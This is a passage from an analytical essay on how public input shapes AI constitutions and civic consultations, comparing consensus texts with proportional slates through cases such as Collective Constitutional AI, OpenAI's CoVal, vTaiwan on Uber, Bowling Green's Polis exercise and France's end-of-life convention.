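On political questions, the model did the opposite and declined more often. As a result, its answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. It is plausible that a constitution built from what both groups accept would lead to answers that don't reflect the politics of the majority or anyone else.

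These tests do not show whether the model follows its constitution, which the researchers could not measure directly. Participants approved separate sentences, and the paper describes no vote on the finished text, so the paradoxes of clause-by-clause approval can arise.

### Whether this was majority rule

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, written mostly in 2024, the legal scholar Caputo (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority". He says the constitution adopted the majority's view on each statement and left minority views aside. He points out that the principles would then govern the model even when its users disagreed with them.

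The description of the voting is inaccurate because a simple majority was not enough to add a statement under group-aware consensus. Even if all 708 members of the larger group approved a statement, 107 members of the smaller group, about a tenth of all participants, could keep it out by not approving it.

But the protection depends on how the dissenters are distributed between the groups. If the same tenth of participants is spread evenly over both groups and unanimously rejects a principle that everyone else approves, the principle still has 90% support in each group and scores 0.81, well above the cut-off. A religious minority could be in that position if its members otherwise vote like their neighbours. For them, the process does work much like majority rule, though with a very high threshold.

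Caputo's other complaint still holds after the correction. The score can protect a group from principles it dislikes, but it cannot give the group anything that only its own members want. This applied to both the larger and the smaller group. Caputo proposes adding higher-order principles for how the model should weigh its values when they conflict, including protections for minorities. But people who disagree about liberty and the common good would probably disagree about those principles too.

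The exercise seems to have had little visible influence on Anthropic's later rules. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) notes that the 79-page constitution the company published in January 2026 does not mention the exercise. Abiri also says the document incorporates none of the exercise's lessons, but this is harder to establish because roughly half of the ideas in the exercise's public constitution were already in Anthropic's earlier one.

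### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI began with an existing text, its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each and explained their choices, without reading the Spec.

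Asking people about replies can reveal disagreements that asking about principles misses. Two people can both approve of "be respectful" and not discover that they disagree until they see an actual reply.

OpenAI compared these answers with the Spec by having GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

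An average agreement of 80% with the Spec does not show whether some group disagrees much more than the rest. Everyone might agree 80% of the time, or three-quarters of people might agree 90% of the time and the remaining quarter only half the time. A slate would be useful in the second case, because that quarter might share a coherent view of what the Spec gets wrong.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and checked whether it would bring the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and wrote proposals. The researcher noticed that participants wanted the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

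OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others to later work, and set others aside on principle or because they were impractical. Reviewers considered risks that participants had no reason to think about when judging a single reply, such as a permissive rule allowing large-scale political manipulation. Reviewers were also less likely to accept changes to the Spec's highest-ranking rules.

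There are good reasons for such a review, but it means OpenAI settled the conflicts. OpenAI also worked mainly with preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreement among participants for future research. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. The participants judged more realistic material than those in Collective Constitutional AI, but had less control over the result.

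### What CoVal keeps and what it drops

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used another part of the same study to find out why people preferred some replies to others. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria for a good reply on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. The cleaned dataset contains 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

OpenAI released two versions of CoVal. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, about 15 for each prompt, including those that contradict one another, so it is in effect a record of disagreement. CoVal-core merges similar criteria and keeps up to four that are compatible and have high average ratings, so it is in effect a small consensus text for each prompt. Its creators say that CoVal-core often reflects the participants' dominant perspectives.

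The published examples show how conflicts disappear between the two versions.

| Request | Conflicting criteria in CoVal-full | Kept in CoVal-core |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a universal basic income would help the US economy | Weigh both sides and reach a conclusion, or let the user reach one | Let the user reach one |
| The economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal | Discuss only the economic advantages, or also assess the effect on gender equality | Mention the effect on gender equality |
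| How a manager can legally avoid hiring women | State a clear moral objection, or keep a neutral and non-judgmental tone | Neither |

In the first two cases, CoVal-core kept only one side's criterion. In the third, it kept neither, just as Collective Constitutional AI dropped the statements about liberty and the common good. CoVal-core still includes instructions to warn the manager about the legal risks and to challenge sexist stereotypes, but none on whether to condemn the request, so the model has to decide that.

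The creators tested both versions on new replies to 140 of the prompts, and 982 people ranked those replies. They scored each reply by how well it met the criteria and compared the resulting order with the crowd's average ranking. CoVal-full put 75% of reply pairs in the same order as the crowd, and CoVal-core 76%.

The test measures how well each version predicts an average ranking, and discarding a minority's criteria may hardly affect that, so the result doesn't show that the conflicting criteria are dispensable. A fair test of what CoVal-core loses would compare the two versions separately for people whose criteria it dropped. When the creators looked at individual choices rather than the average, both versions picked the preferred reply only a little over 60% of the time.

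CoVal-full is not a proportional slate either. Its scoring formula weights each criterion by its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated at 10 therefore counts as much as one that 16 people rated at 5 on average. The criteria are also not grouped by viewpoint, so a reader cannot tell whether the person who wanted a moral objection also wanted the stereotypes challenged.

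### A slate on chatbot personalization

Only one exercise produced a slate, a pilot that Fish and colleagues ran in 2023 under an OpenAI grant programme for democratic input to AI. They asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to individual users and condensed the answers into five statements. In a new sample of 100 people, 75 said that a statement on the slate captured their opinion "perfectly" and another 18 said "mostly".

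As in the later trial on abortion, people could find their view in any of five statements, which raises the score. The score is less interesting than the statements' three main concerns, which were privacy and data security, user control, and truthfulness.

A developer can try to address all three at once, so the slate works as a list of requirements for a single policy, and few people would have to give anything up. A slate on abortion is much harder to combine because its statements call for incompatible laws. Organisers can't know in advance which kind of slate they will get, and even a compatible list leaves many decisions to be made. For example, personalization requires the chatbot to store information about the user, so somebody still has to decide how much privacy to trade for it.

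### Agreement on prose and on a budget

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, which Google DeepMind published with a University of Chicago researcher in November 2026, suggests that people may accept written principles too easily for their agreement to mean much. The researchers first worked with simulated participants, which were personas invented by a language model. Each persona's AI agent interviewed it and represented it in a group of five. The groups wrote three to ten rules for "swarms" of AI agents that work together.

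In all 1,000 such discussions, the agents agreed by the earliest round at which the discussion could end. The researchers wanted to study real disagreement, so they replaced the written policy with a budget. Each group had to divide all of it among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and payment for personal data.

The personas rated their own group's rules at 4.65 out of 5 for how well the rules represented their perspective. They rated another group's rules at 3.97, which is still high for a policy that someone else's agents wrote. A persona found the rule it wanted most in its own group's text in 90% of cases, and in the other group's text in 69%.

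Part of this agreement was genuine, since more than 900 of the personas' 1,000 policies required human approval for some kinds of action. But a list of rules also lets everyone add a favourite without removing anyone else's, unlike a budget, where more money for one priority means less for another.

The researchers measured how closely the group's budget matched each persona's own. If a persona wants to split the money 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among four priorities, and the group gives each 25%, the persona would move 20% of the money, so the match is 80%. In a version of the experiment that used only Google's models as agents, the average match was 75%, which means a typical persona would still have moved a quarter of the money after its group had agreed.

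The same problem may affect Collective Constitutional AI. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes and suggest that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". But participants could vote for both helpfulness and harmlessness without giving up any of either. The votes show that people share many values, but they are weak evidence of how people want the model to act when those values conflict. To find that out, organisers would have to make participants choose, either by dividing a limited number of points among the principles or by judging replies in which two principles conflict.

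The evidence on the written policies comes only from simulated personas, and language models tend to agree more readily than people do. The researchers gave their 746 human participants the budget task instead. On a ten-point scale, people gave an average rating of 7.6 to joining a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 to having an agent speak for them, and 6.1 to giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy. Nobody has checked whether people are as easily satisfied with the written policies as the personas were.

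The simulated budget discussions also revealed a risk in having agents negotiate an AI constitution. Personas had more influence when they told their agents to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and so did agents that spoke later in each round. A bloc that tells its agents to be brief and cooperative could lose influence for reasons unrelated to its size or arguments.

### A slate as material for drafters

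A slate cannot serve directly as the model's default constitution, because the model needs one set of rules, but it could help the people who write one. In Collective Constitutional AI, the selection rule hid the public's division over liberty and the common good. A statement from each opinion group would have shown drafters that division and roughly how many people were on each side. They might then have written a rule for such questions, perhaps that the model should present both positions and favour neither unless the user asks for one.

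Slates also suit the way companies now write these documents. Abiri describes Anthropic's 2026 constitution as an extended explanation of *why* the model should behave in certain ways, whereas the 2023 version was a list of principles. Drafters of an explanation can get much more from a statement that covers a whole viewpoint, with its reasons, than from votes on single sentences.

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, built a system that splits people's own descriptions of how AI should behave into separate principles, then groups these with a method designed to represent different values proportionally. A language model summarises each group as one candidate principle. The final constitution has ten principles, five from these descriptions and five from the reasons people gave for preferring one AI reply to another.

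However, the process loses this proportionality when the system ranks the groups by how similar their members' principles are. A small group with uniform wording can then rank above a large one with varied wording. A slate is useful to drafters only if they or their software track each group's size until the text is finished.

### A slate as a check on a draft

Drafters could also write the constitution first, then use a slate to look for blocs whose concerns are missing from it. They would show each bloc the draft next to the bloc's own statement and ask what is missing. If a quarter of participants say the draft omits their main concern, the drafters can revise the draft or explain why they won't.

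People need to read a whole draft to notice what it leaves out. Bell and colleagues asked 51 people to compare their constitution with one from an older method that uses only preferences between replies, and 41 preferred the new one. Another 50 people, who rated principles from the two texts one at a time, showed no clear preference. A likely reason is that the older method produced mostly rules about style. Each rule was unobjectionable on its own, and only readers of the full text could notice that it contained little about ethics or fairness. Bell and colleagues regard their constitution as a candidate that stakeholders should discuss and ratify before anyone trains a model on it.

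The check will be too easy to pass if it only asks people whether they feel represented. The personas in the swarm experiment gave almost 4 out of 5 to rules from a discussion they took no part in. Organisers should therefore include a text written for a different group as a baseline, and have people judge both the draft and replies that follow from it. For the earlier stage, Caputo similarly suggests that participants choose principles and then decide how these apply to sample cases.

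Of the four uses, this one seems the most valuable for the effort, because the slate does not have to be perfect. A slate that misses a bloc makes the check less thorough but does not harm the constitution.

### Alternative settings for different users

A company could also turn the statements in a slate into settings and let users choose among them. Caputo raises the possibility of "personal alignment", in which people set the values of the AI they use in daily life, so that a majority does not impose its morality on private conversations. OpenAI says its work on a single set of defaults could lead to several sets, each reflecting a different perspective. Each conversation would still follow one set of rules, but the set could differ from user to user.

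This works well for differences that concern only the user. Someone who wants the chatbot to reach a conclusion about basic income and someone who wants to reach their own can both have what they want. The same goes for preferences about how blunt or religiously informed the answers are.

Letting users choose their own settings works badly when a rule protects other people. In the hiring example, the manager could reasonably choose a neutral tone, but a setting that helped him discriminate would harm the women who apply. Many participants also hold views about how *everyone's* chatbot should behave. A person who thinks that AI should put the common good first gets little from a private setting if other users can switch theirs to the opposite. The company also still has to choose a default for users who never change their settings.

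Separate rules already exist in one form. As Abiri points out, Anthropic says that its constitution covers its general-access models and that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. Those differences result from who the customer is and what the model is for, not from public disagreement about values.

### A public record of dissent

A company could publish the slate beside the constitution, much as a citizens' assembly attaches a minority report. Huang and colleagues have already released their participants' statements and votes, and OpenAI has released its survey data, but few people will work through 38,252 votes or 15,000 criteria to find out what a minority wanted. A page listing five statements, with the number of people behind each and the company's response, would be far easier to use.

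Such a page would also make it harder to present a constitution as simply "what the public wants". Readers could see that the two groups in Anthropic's exercise disagreed about liberty and that the constitution leaves the subject out. When a company revised its rules, readers could check whether a position it had set aside was still missing and whether the reasons for excluding it still applied.

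Recording dissent does not give dissenters any power. Abiri distinguishes transparency from legitimacy, and argues that publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to the people it governs. The same is true of publishing objections to the document. A company can publish a slate of statements and still train the model exactly as it had planned, unless an outside body can hold it accountable.

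## The record of public consultations and how readers use the results

Governments can set aside the results of a consultation as easily as companies can, so a fair account of one has to include what the authority did afterwards. Four well-known processes produced quite different documents.

| Process | What readers received | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan on Uber, 2015 | Points that both opinion groups approved | Talks with the companies, then new taxi rules |
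| Bowling Green, Kentucky, 2025 | AI summaries by topic, with levels of agreement | Volunteers gave the county nine priorities |
| French convention on the end of life, 2022–23 | One report with votes and both sides' reasons | A government bill and a long parliamentary debate |
| Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review, from 2010 | One page of shared findings and opposing arguments | Voters made the decision |

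### Agreed points on Uber in Taiwan

vTaiwan is a consultation process that g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers, built after Taiwan's student-led protests of 2014. In its 2015 consultation on Uber, the software sorted participants into two groups, but neither group's position went forward. As MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) recounts, the result was a list of seven comments that almost everyone approved. One asked the government to set up a fair regulatory regime. Another would have let drivers work for several fleets and platforms.

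The agreed points helped set the agenda for a live-streamed meeting on 27 August 2015. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* lists what the parties offered there. Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators, and to review its liability insurance with the transport minister. Taiwan Taxi Fleet promised better service in exchange for prices that vary with demand. In May 2016 the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus. The new rules no longer required taxis to be yellow, and they allowed high-end app-based services that did not undercut existing fares.

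Audrey Tang, who took the points into the talks and later became digital minister, has described a similar outcome, in which Uber became a registered taxi fleet that never undercuts the meter and taxis can charge more when demand fluctuates. The government clearly used this output. It was useful because negotiators could start from items both sides accepted, and nobody treated seven short comments as a finished law.

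However, the comments did not resolve the consultation's opening question of whether UberX had to follow the same laws as taxi and car rental companies. A taxi driver and an Uber driver can both want "fair" rules and mean opposite things. In December 2016, an opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2016) still predicted that an amended law would cause Uber to lose many of its drivers, although 76.4% of residents polled in six large municipalities wanted the company to stay.

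Uber later restarted its service under an agreement with the ministry to work through rental car companies. Two years after that, the ministry proposed changing the rental rules. In *Service Continues*, Uber complains that the ministry excluded drivers, consumers and platforms from the new consultation.

### How the same votes looked to different readers

Uber also published its own interpretation of the 2015 votes. On one statement about safety, 81% of people who had used Uber agreed, compared with 34% of those who had not. Uber concluded that it urgently needed to publicise its safety features, and it partly attributed non-users' doubts to misunderstanding. A taxi association could have used the same 34% to argue for stricter rules. Breaking down the votes showed which group was more opposed, but readers could still find reasons to dismiss that opposition.

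The two opinion groups are also open to doubt. In *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng reconstructed how the software grouped the 1,737 participants each day. The software found four groups on the first official day of voting, three on the second and two on the third. Many people in the "anti-Uber" group liked the cheap service, and some seemed willing to let the company adapt to the law. Moats and Tseng therefore think it is more accurate to say that this group opposed legalising Uber in its present form.

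They also found that the split into two groups came slightly before a run of comments that were simply for or against the company. This timing does not show that the display caused the polarisation. Their graphs also leave out negative votes, which may make the groups look closer than they were. But if officials had received a slate of two statements labelled "pro-Uber" and "anti-Uber", they would have misunderstood what the second group wanted.

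Organisers influenced the list of agreed points too. They opened with a yes-or-no question, and moderators deleted or reworded many comments. One comment, probably a moderator's shorter version of several deleted ones, argued that the government should suspend Uber and that citizens did not need to give their opinions. It received more negative votes than any other comment.

Officials could have received a different selection from the same votes. vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客*, a version of the consultation page with added selection tools, applies a consensus rule and several proportional rules to the comments. It also measures *inclusion*, the percentage of participants who approved at least one selected comment. Inclusion is a poor test of whether a minority has its own statement, because a list of near-unanimous comments would also score close to 100%.

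### Agreement that did not become law

Another vTaiwan consultation produced much more specific advice. In 2016 about 450 people discussed online alcohol sales, an issue that officials, merchants and social groups had failed to resolve in years of talks. They recommended making it harder for children to buy alcohol by limiting sales to a few platforms, requiring payment by credit card and having customers collect their purchases at convenience stores. The government put the suggestions into a draft bill within weeks. A new administration then took office and withdrew all pending bills, and this one never became law.

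The text was about as clear as an official could want, so its failure had little to do with the format. vTaiwan's website reported 26 cases by August 2018, with "decisive government action" in 80% of them, but the government had no duty to follow the results. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped create the process, called it "a tiger without teeth". The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* notes that staff of the responsible agencies must take part, but this only requires them to attend.

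Tang has said that vTaiwan's legitimacy rested on getting all the domestic stakeholders to turn up and agree, so that nobody in the media or parliament could deny there was a consensus. Tang added that the existing process did not work for Uber. A slate would not have protected officials in this way, because anyone in parliament could have pointed to the statement that opposed them.

Officials who look only for agreement can miss how people divided on the original question, as a later case shows. On Join, a government platform that also uses Polis, more than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to punish drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse by caning. At first there were three camps: one supported caning, one opposed it, and one considered it too light a punishment. The points of consensus that eventually emerged were about prevention instead, and by August 2018 the proposals under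 consideration included alcohol locks and confiscating drunk drivers' cars.

MIT Technology Review suggests that people had concluded that caning was the wrong question, which may be true of many of them. But the agreed points do not show how many people still wanted caning, or something harsher, and those people could reasonably feel that nobody had answered them. A short slate of statements beside the prevention measures would have shown their position without requiring the government to adopt it.

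### What Bowling Green's report emphasised

Bowling Green is the main city of Warren County, Kentucky, which expects to grow from about 150,000 people to 233,000 by 2050. In February and March 2025, the county asked residents what they wanted to see in the area over the next 25 years. Over 33 days, 7,890 people cast 1,034,868 votes on about 4,000 ideas in Polis. Sensemaker, an AI tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, then sorted the ideas into 12 topics and about 70 subtopics. (PROSE, the slate-writing system, was later tested on a small part of these data.)

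*We Asked. You answered* (Innovation Engine, 2025) is a local strategy firm's public report on the results of a consultation. It acknowledges that residents agreed on some things more than others, then adds that "we did agree on a lot" and lists popular subjects such as sidewalks, grocery stores and flood preparation. Its AI-written summary of housing mentions affordable homes, responsible development regulations and solutions to homelessness, but does not identify which solutions divided residents. Readers who want the agreement rate for each idea have to look it up in the full dataset, which is public.

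Doug Gorman, the county's elected head, also emphasised the agreement, and this clear agreement led him to act. The Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* (2025) reported that he was pleased with the over 80% positive feedback on redeveloping the riverfront. The county then approached the federal government for riverfront funding, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8,000 residents' ideas*.

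More than half of the ideas had at least 80% agreement. This is encouraging, but as in Collective Constitutional AI, nobody had to choose between the ideas. Woodruff and Carlson note in *How a Kentucky community is using AI to help people* that some of the priorities conflict. They interviewed a dairy farmer who needs more land but sees it going to houses and roads, and a homeowner who wants more affordable housing. Both could approve of protecting farmland and building homes, yet still disagree when the county proposes homes on a particular field.

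Some of the most striking agreement also came from very few people. The newspaper listed ideas that nobody had opposed, including one with 28 votes in favour and another with 58, each less than 1% of the participants. The average idea received about 263 votes. If 90% of residents supported an idea, a random sample of 28 would be unanimous about one time in 20. With thousands of ideas, some will look unanimous by luck, so a list of agreed points should require a minimum number of votes as well as a minimum approval rate.

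### Turning votes into a plan

County planners needed the results reorganised to fit the fixed chapters of a comprehensive plan, which cover subjects such as housing and transportation. *Community Sentiment Analysis* (2026) grouped the ideas under those chapters. It also used a *consensus index*, which measures how evenly support or opposition is spread across the groups of voters. The index distinguishes ideas that most groups support, ideas that most groups oppose, and ideas that divide the groups.

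The findings are much more specific about disagreement than the public summary was.

| Subject | Strong support | Mixed or negative reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | More affordable and varied homes | Rent regulation, mandates and tax-based solutions |
| Energy | Solar power and efficiency | Nuclear energy and universal mandates |
| Transportation | Sidewalks, safer crossings and better buses | Large bypasses and moving the airport |
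| Economy | Better-paid jobs and help for small businesses | Branding the city as an "AI capital" |

On housing and energy, residents tend to agree on a goal but disagree about how to reach it. A statement such as "Bowling Green wants affordable housing" would be accurate, but a planner who relied on it might be surprised by residents' reaction to rent regulation.

The right-hand column combines ideas that almost everyone dislikes with ideas that divide residents, as the analysis's own summaries often do. This is unfortunate because the two call for different responses. The county can drop a widely disliked idea, such as more billboards along the highway, but dropping a divisive one means siding with its opponents. The index can show which kind each idea is, so the summaries could too.

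The analysis cannot show whether the people who oppose rent regulation also want to protect farmland, so it is not a slate. Its creators describe it as a starting point for committees, not a replacement for deliberation.

Three weeks later, on 30 April 2026, Warren County's governing body received a much more unified document, the *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which presents nine priority initiatives. About 100 community leaders, working in eight groups, had combined the public's ideas with their own. Innovation Engine then merged the groups' reports, guided by a steering committee. The first initiative is to tell the area's story with "oneness". Another promises "innovative approaches" to housing needs, which leaves the disputed policies undecided.

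Commissioners can read the nine initiatives quickly, and some are concrete, such as developing the riverfront and building an indoor sports complex. But the list does not separate what thousands of residents supported from what 100 leaders added, and it gives no opposing positions. To learn how residents would react to a particular housing policy, a commissioner would have to consult the other document. The National Association of Counties' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning* (2026) described the input as the start of a blueprint for the county's future, so its effect on most decisions was still unknown as of August 2026.

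Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that AI summaries tend to "sand down disagreements". In one hypothetical example, people are split over whether to fund rural clinics or urban hospitals, and the summary reports broad agreement on expanding healthcare infrastructure. In Bowling Green, anyone can check the summaries against the votes. This safeguard works less well for consultations that collect only free text. For those, Weinberg wants independent tests of whether a tool preserves dissenting and rare contributions as well as human readers do, and would rule out tools that fail.

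### Majority and minority positions in France

The French Citizens' Convention on the End of Life included its members' disagreement in its main report. From December 2022 to April 2023, 184 randomly selected members considered whether France's rules on end-of-life care suited the situations people face, and 75.6% favoured allowing some form of assisted dying. The report gives the majority's reasons and conditions, along with the minority's reasons for opposing any such change. Members agreed much more widely that patients needed better access to palliative care.

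The final report won 92% of the votes. If the same people voted on both the report and assisted dying, its best-known recommendation, at least 16% of them approved the report without supporting assisted dying. They made up about two-thirds of those who did not support it. They could accept the report as a fair account of a disagreement they had lost, which is close to what Dryzek and Niemeyer mean by meta-consensus.

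President Emmanuel Macron promised a bill by the end of summer 2023, but the government did not present one until April 2024, and an early election interrupted the debate. In May 2025 the National Assembly passed two separate bills at first reading, one on palliative care without opposition and one on assisted dying by 305 votes to 199.

The deputies therefore agreed and disagreed on much the same issues as the convention. This suggests that the format gave the government a realistic picture, though it does not prove that the convention influenced the deputies, since the division over assisted dying was old and well known. A consensus statement about dignity and better care could have won nearly everyone's approval without giving the government any information about the hardest vote it would face.

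### Shared findings and opposing arguments in Oregon

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review produces statements for voters rather than officials. A panel of about 24 randomly selected voters spends several days questioning campaigners and experts about a state ballot measure, then writes a one-page statement. The state prints this statement in the official pamphlet it mails to voters. The statement begins with findings the panel considers reliable and important, followed by arguments for and against the measure.

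In this setting nobody needs a compromise, because the wording of the measure is fixed and voters can only accept or reject it. The shared findings give both sides the same facts to start from, and each side makes its case in its own set of arguments.

The early statements also reported how many panellists took each side. In 2010, the panel opposed longer mandatory sentences for certain repeat offenders by 21 to 3 and supported medical marijuana dispensaries by 13 to 11. Voters passed the sentencing measure with about 57% of the vote, despite the panel's near-unanimous opposition, and rejected the dispensaries with about 56% against.

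Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, in *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (2018), ran an online survey experiment on the sentencing measure. Reading the panel's statement affected what voters knew about the issue and how they intended to vote. The experiment tested the statement as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of the shared findings from that of the lopsided count.

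### What a threshold would have changed

Applying the usual majority rule and newDemocracy's 80% threshold to the votes above shows how much depends on the choice.

| Vote | Share on the winning side | Simple majority | 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: allow assisted dying | 75.6% | passes | fails |
| France: adopt the whole report | 92% | passes | passes |
| Oregon: oppose longer sentences | 87.5% | passes | passes |
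| Oregon: support marijuana dispensaries | 54% | passes | fails |

Under the 80% rule, the French convention could have adopted its report but could not have recommended assisted dying. Members would have had to move the recommendation to a section on unresolved questions or find a narrower version that more of them could accept. A high threshold gives a single text more weight when it passes, but the text may leave out the subject the authority asked about.

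The threshold also favours the status quo. If 75.6% want to change a law and the proposal fails, the law stays as it is, although at most 24.4% prefer that. This matters less when the report includes the vote and both sides' reasons, because the authority can still see the large majority and decide whether it is enough. A minority report has a similar effect under majority rule. In both cases, readers learn more when the text gives numbers and reasons than when it gives only the recommendations that passed.

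### Whether unanimity makes readers trust a result

In *Conditional legitimacy* (2019), Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues asked Norwegians about hypothetical referendums on European Union membership. People were more willing to see the government follow the result when the majority was large, and also when they liked the outcome. Although the experiment concerned referendums rather than public consultations, it supports organisers' hope that near-unanimity will persuade the public.

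In *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion* (2014), Salamone studied reactions to US Supreme Court decisions and found that published dissent can make ideological opponents more willing to accept a ruling. A dissent may show them that someone made their argument and that the judges considered it. The French report's treatment of the minority could have the same effect on readers who oppose assisted dying.

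These findings are compatible, since a large majority may reassure people who have no strong view and a visible dissent may reassure those who have lost. But citizens' panels lack the authority of a court or a referendum, and neither experiment tested a slate. A slate of five statements has no winning side, so it might look more like a failure to decide than a decision with a respectful dissent.

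Readers' view of the process probably matters as well. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland review research on deliberation and report that people accept even unfavourable outcomes more readily if they believe the process was fair and inclusive. An AI-written claim of consensus could undermine that belief if participants do not recognise their own views in it.

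### What officials can use

There is little direct evidence from officials. Apolitical reports that 96% of local leaders in Bowling Green said the AI-generated report made it easier to represent their community, but its case study, written with the help of AI, does not give the number of leaders surveyed. A survey also found that the tool saved an average of 28 days of work, but Jigsaw, which made the tool, conducted that survey, according to Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning*. Of the residents surveyed, 83% expected the report to lead to a better plan, according to Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI*, a page that promotes the product.

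These figures suggest that leaders liked having a report, as would be expected when the alternative was reading 4,000 ideas. They do not show whether the leaders would have preferred one text, a slate or the table of agreement and disagreement that planners later used. None of these consultations or surveys gave the same officials both a consensus statement and a proportional slate, so the best evidence is what officials did with the documents they received.

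Readers of the results acted most readily on specific points of agreement. Tang could take seven comments into a negotiation, and Gorman could cite 80% support for the riverfront when the county sought funding. If the consultation had instead produced five statements about the county's future, Gorman would first have had to work out which projects they had in common.

An agreed text is less useful for anticipating opposition. Gorman told Woodruff and Carlson that a typical town hall meeting attracts 23 people, of whom 20 are unhappy. The online vote corrects the impression that everyone is against everything, but someone who mildly dislikes an idea and someone willing to sue over it cast the same vote. The 20 unhappy people may still be the ones who turn up when the county approves a project. A statement written from their viewpoint would show officials what these people object to and perhaps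 what change would satisfy them.

A slate also lets officials pick the statement they already favoured, as in the town example, whereas a council that ignores a single agreed text visibly departs from it. But a single text offers limited protection, because officials can interpret vague wording as they please. The phrase "a fair regulatory regime", for example, would have fitted almost any law on Uber.

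Taiwan's Join platform has a rule that would limit this freedom. If a petition gets more than 5,000 signatures, any agency that has agreed to take part must answer it point by point and explain what it accepts or rejects. A council that received a slate could follow the same rule and respond to every statement. It could still choose its favourite, but it would have to explain publicly to the other blocs why it rejected their statements.
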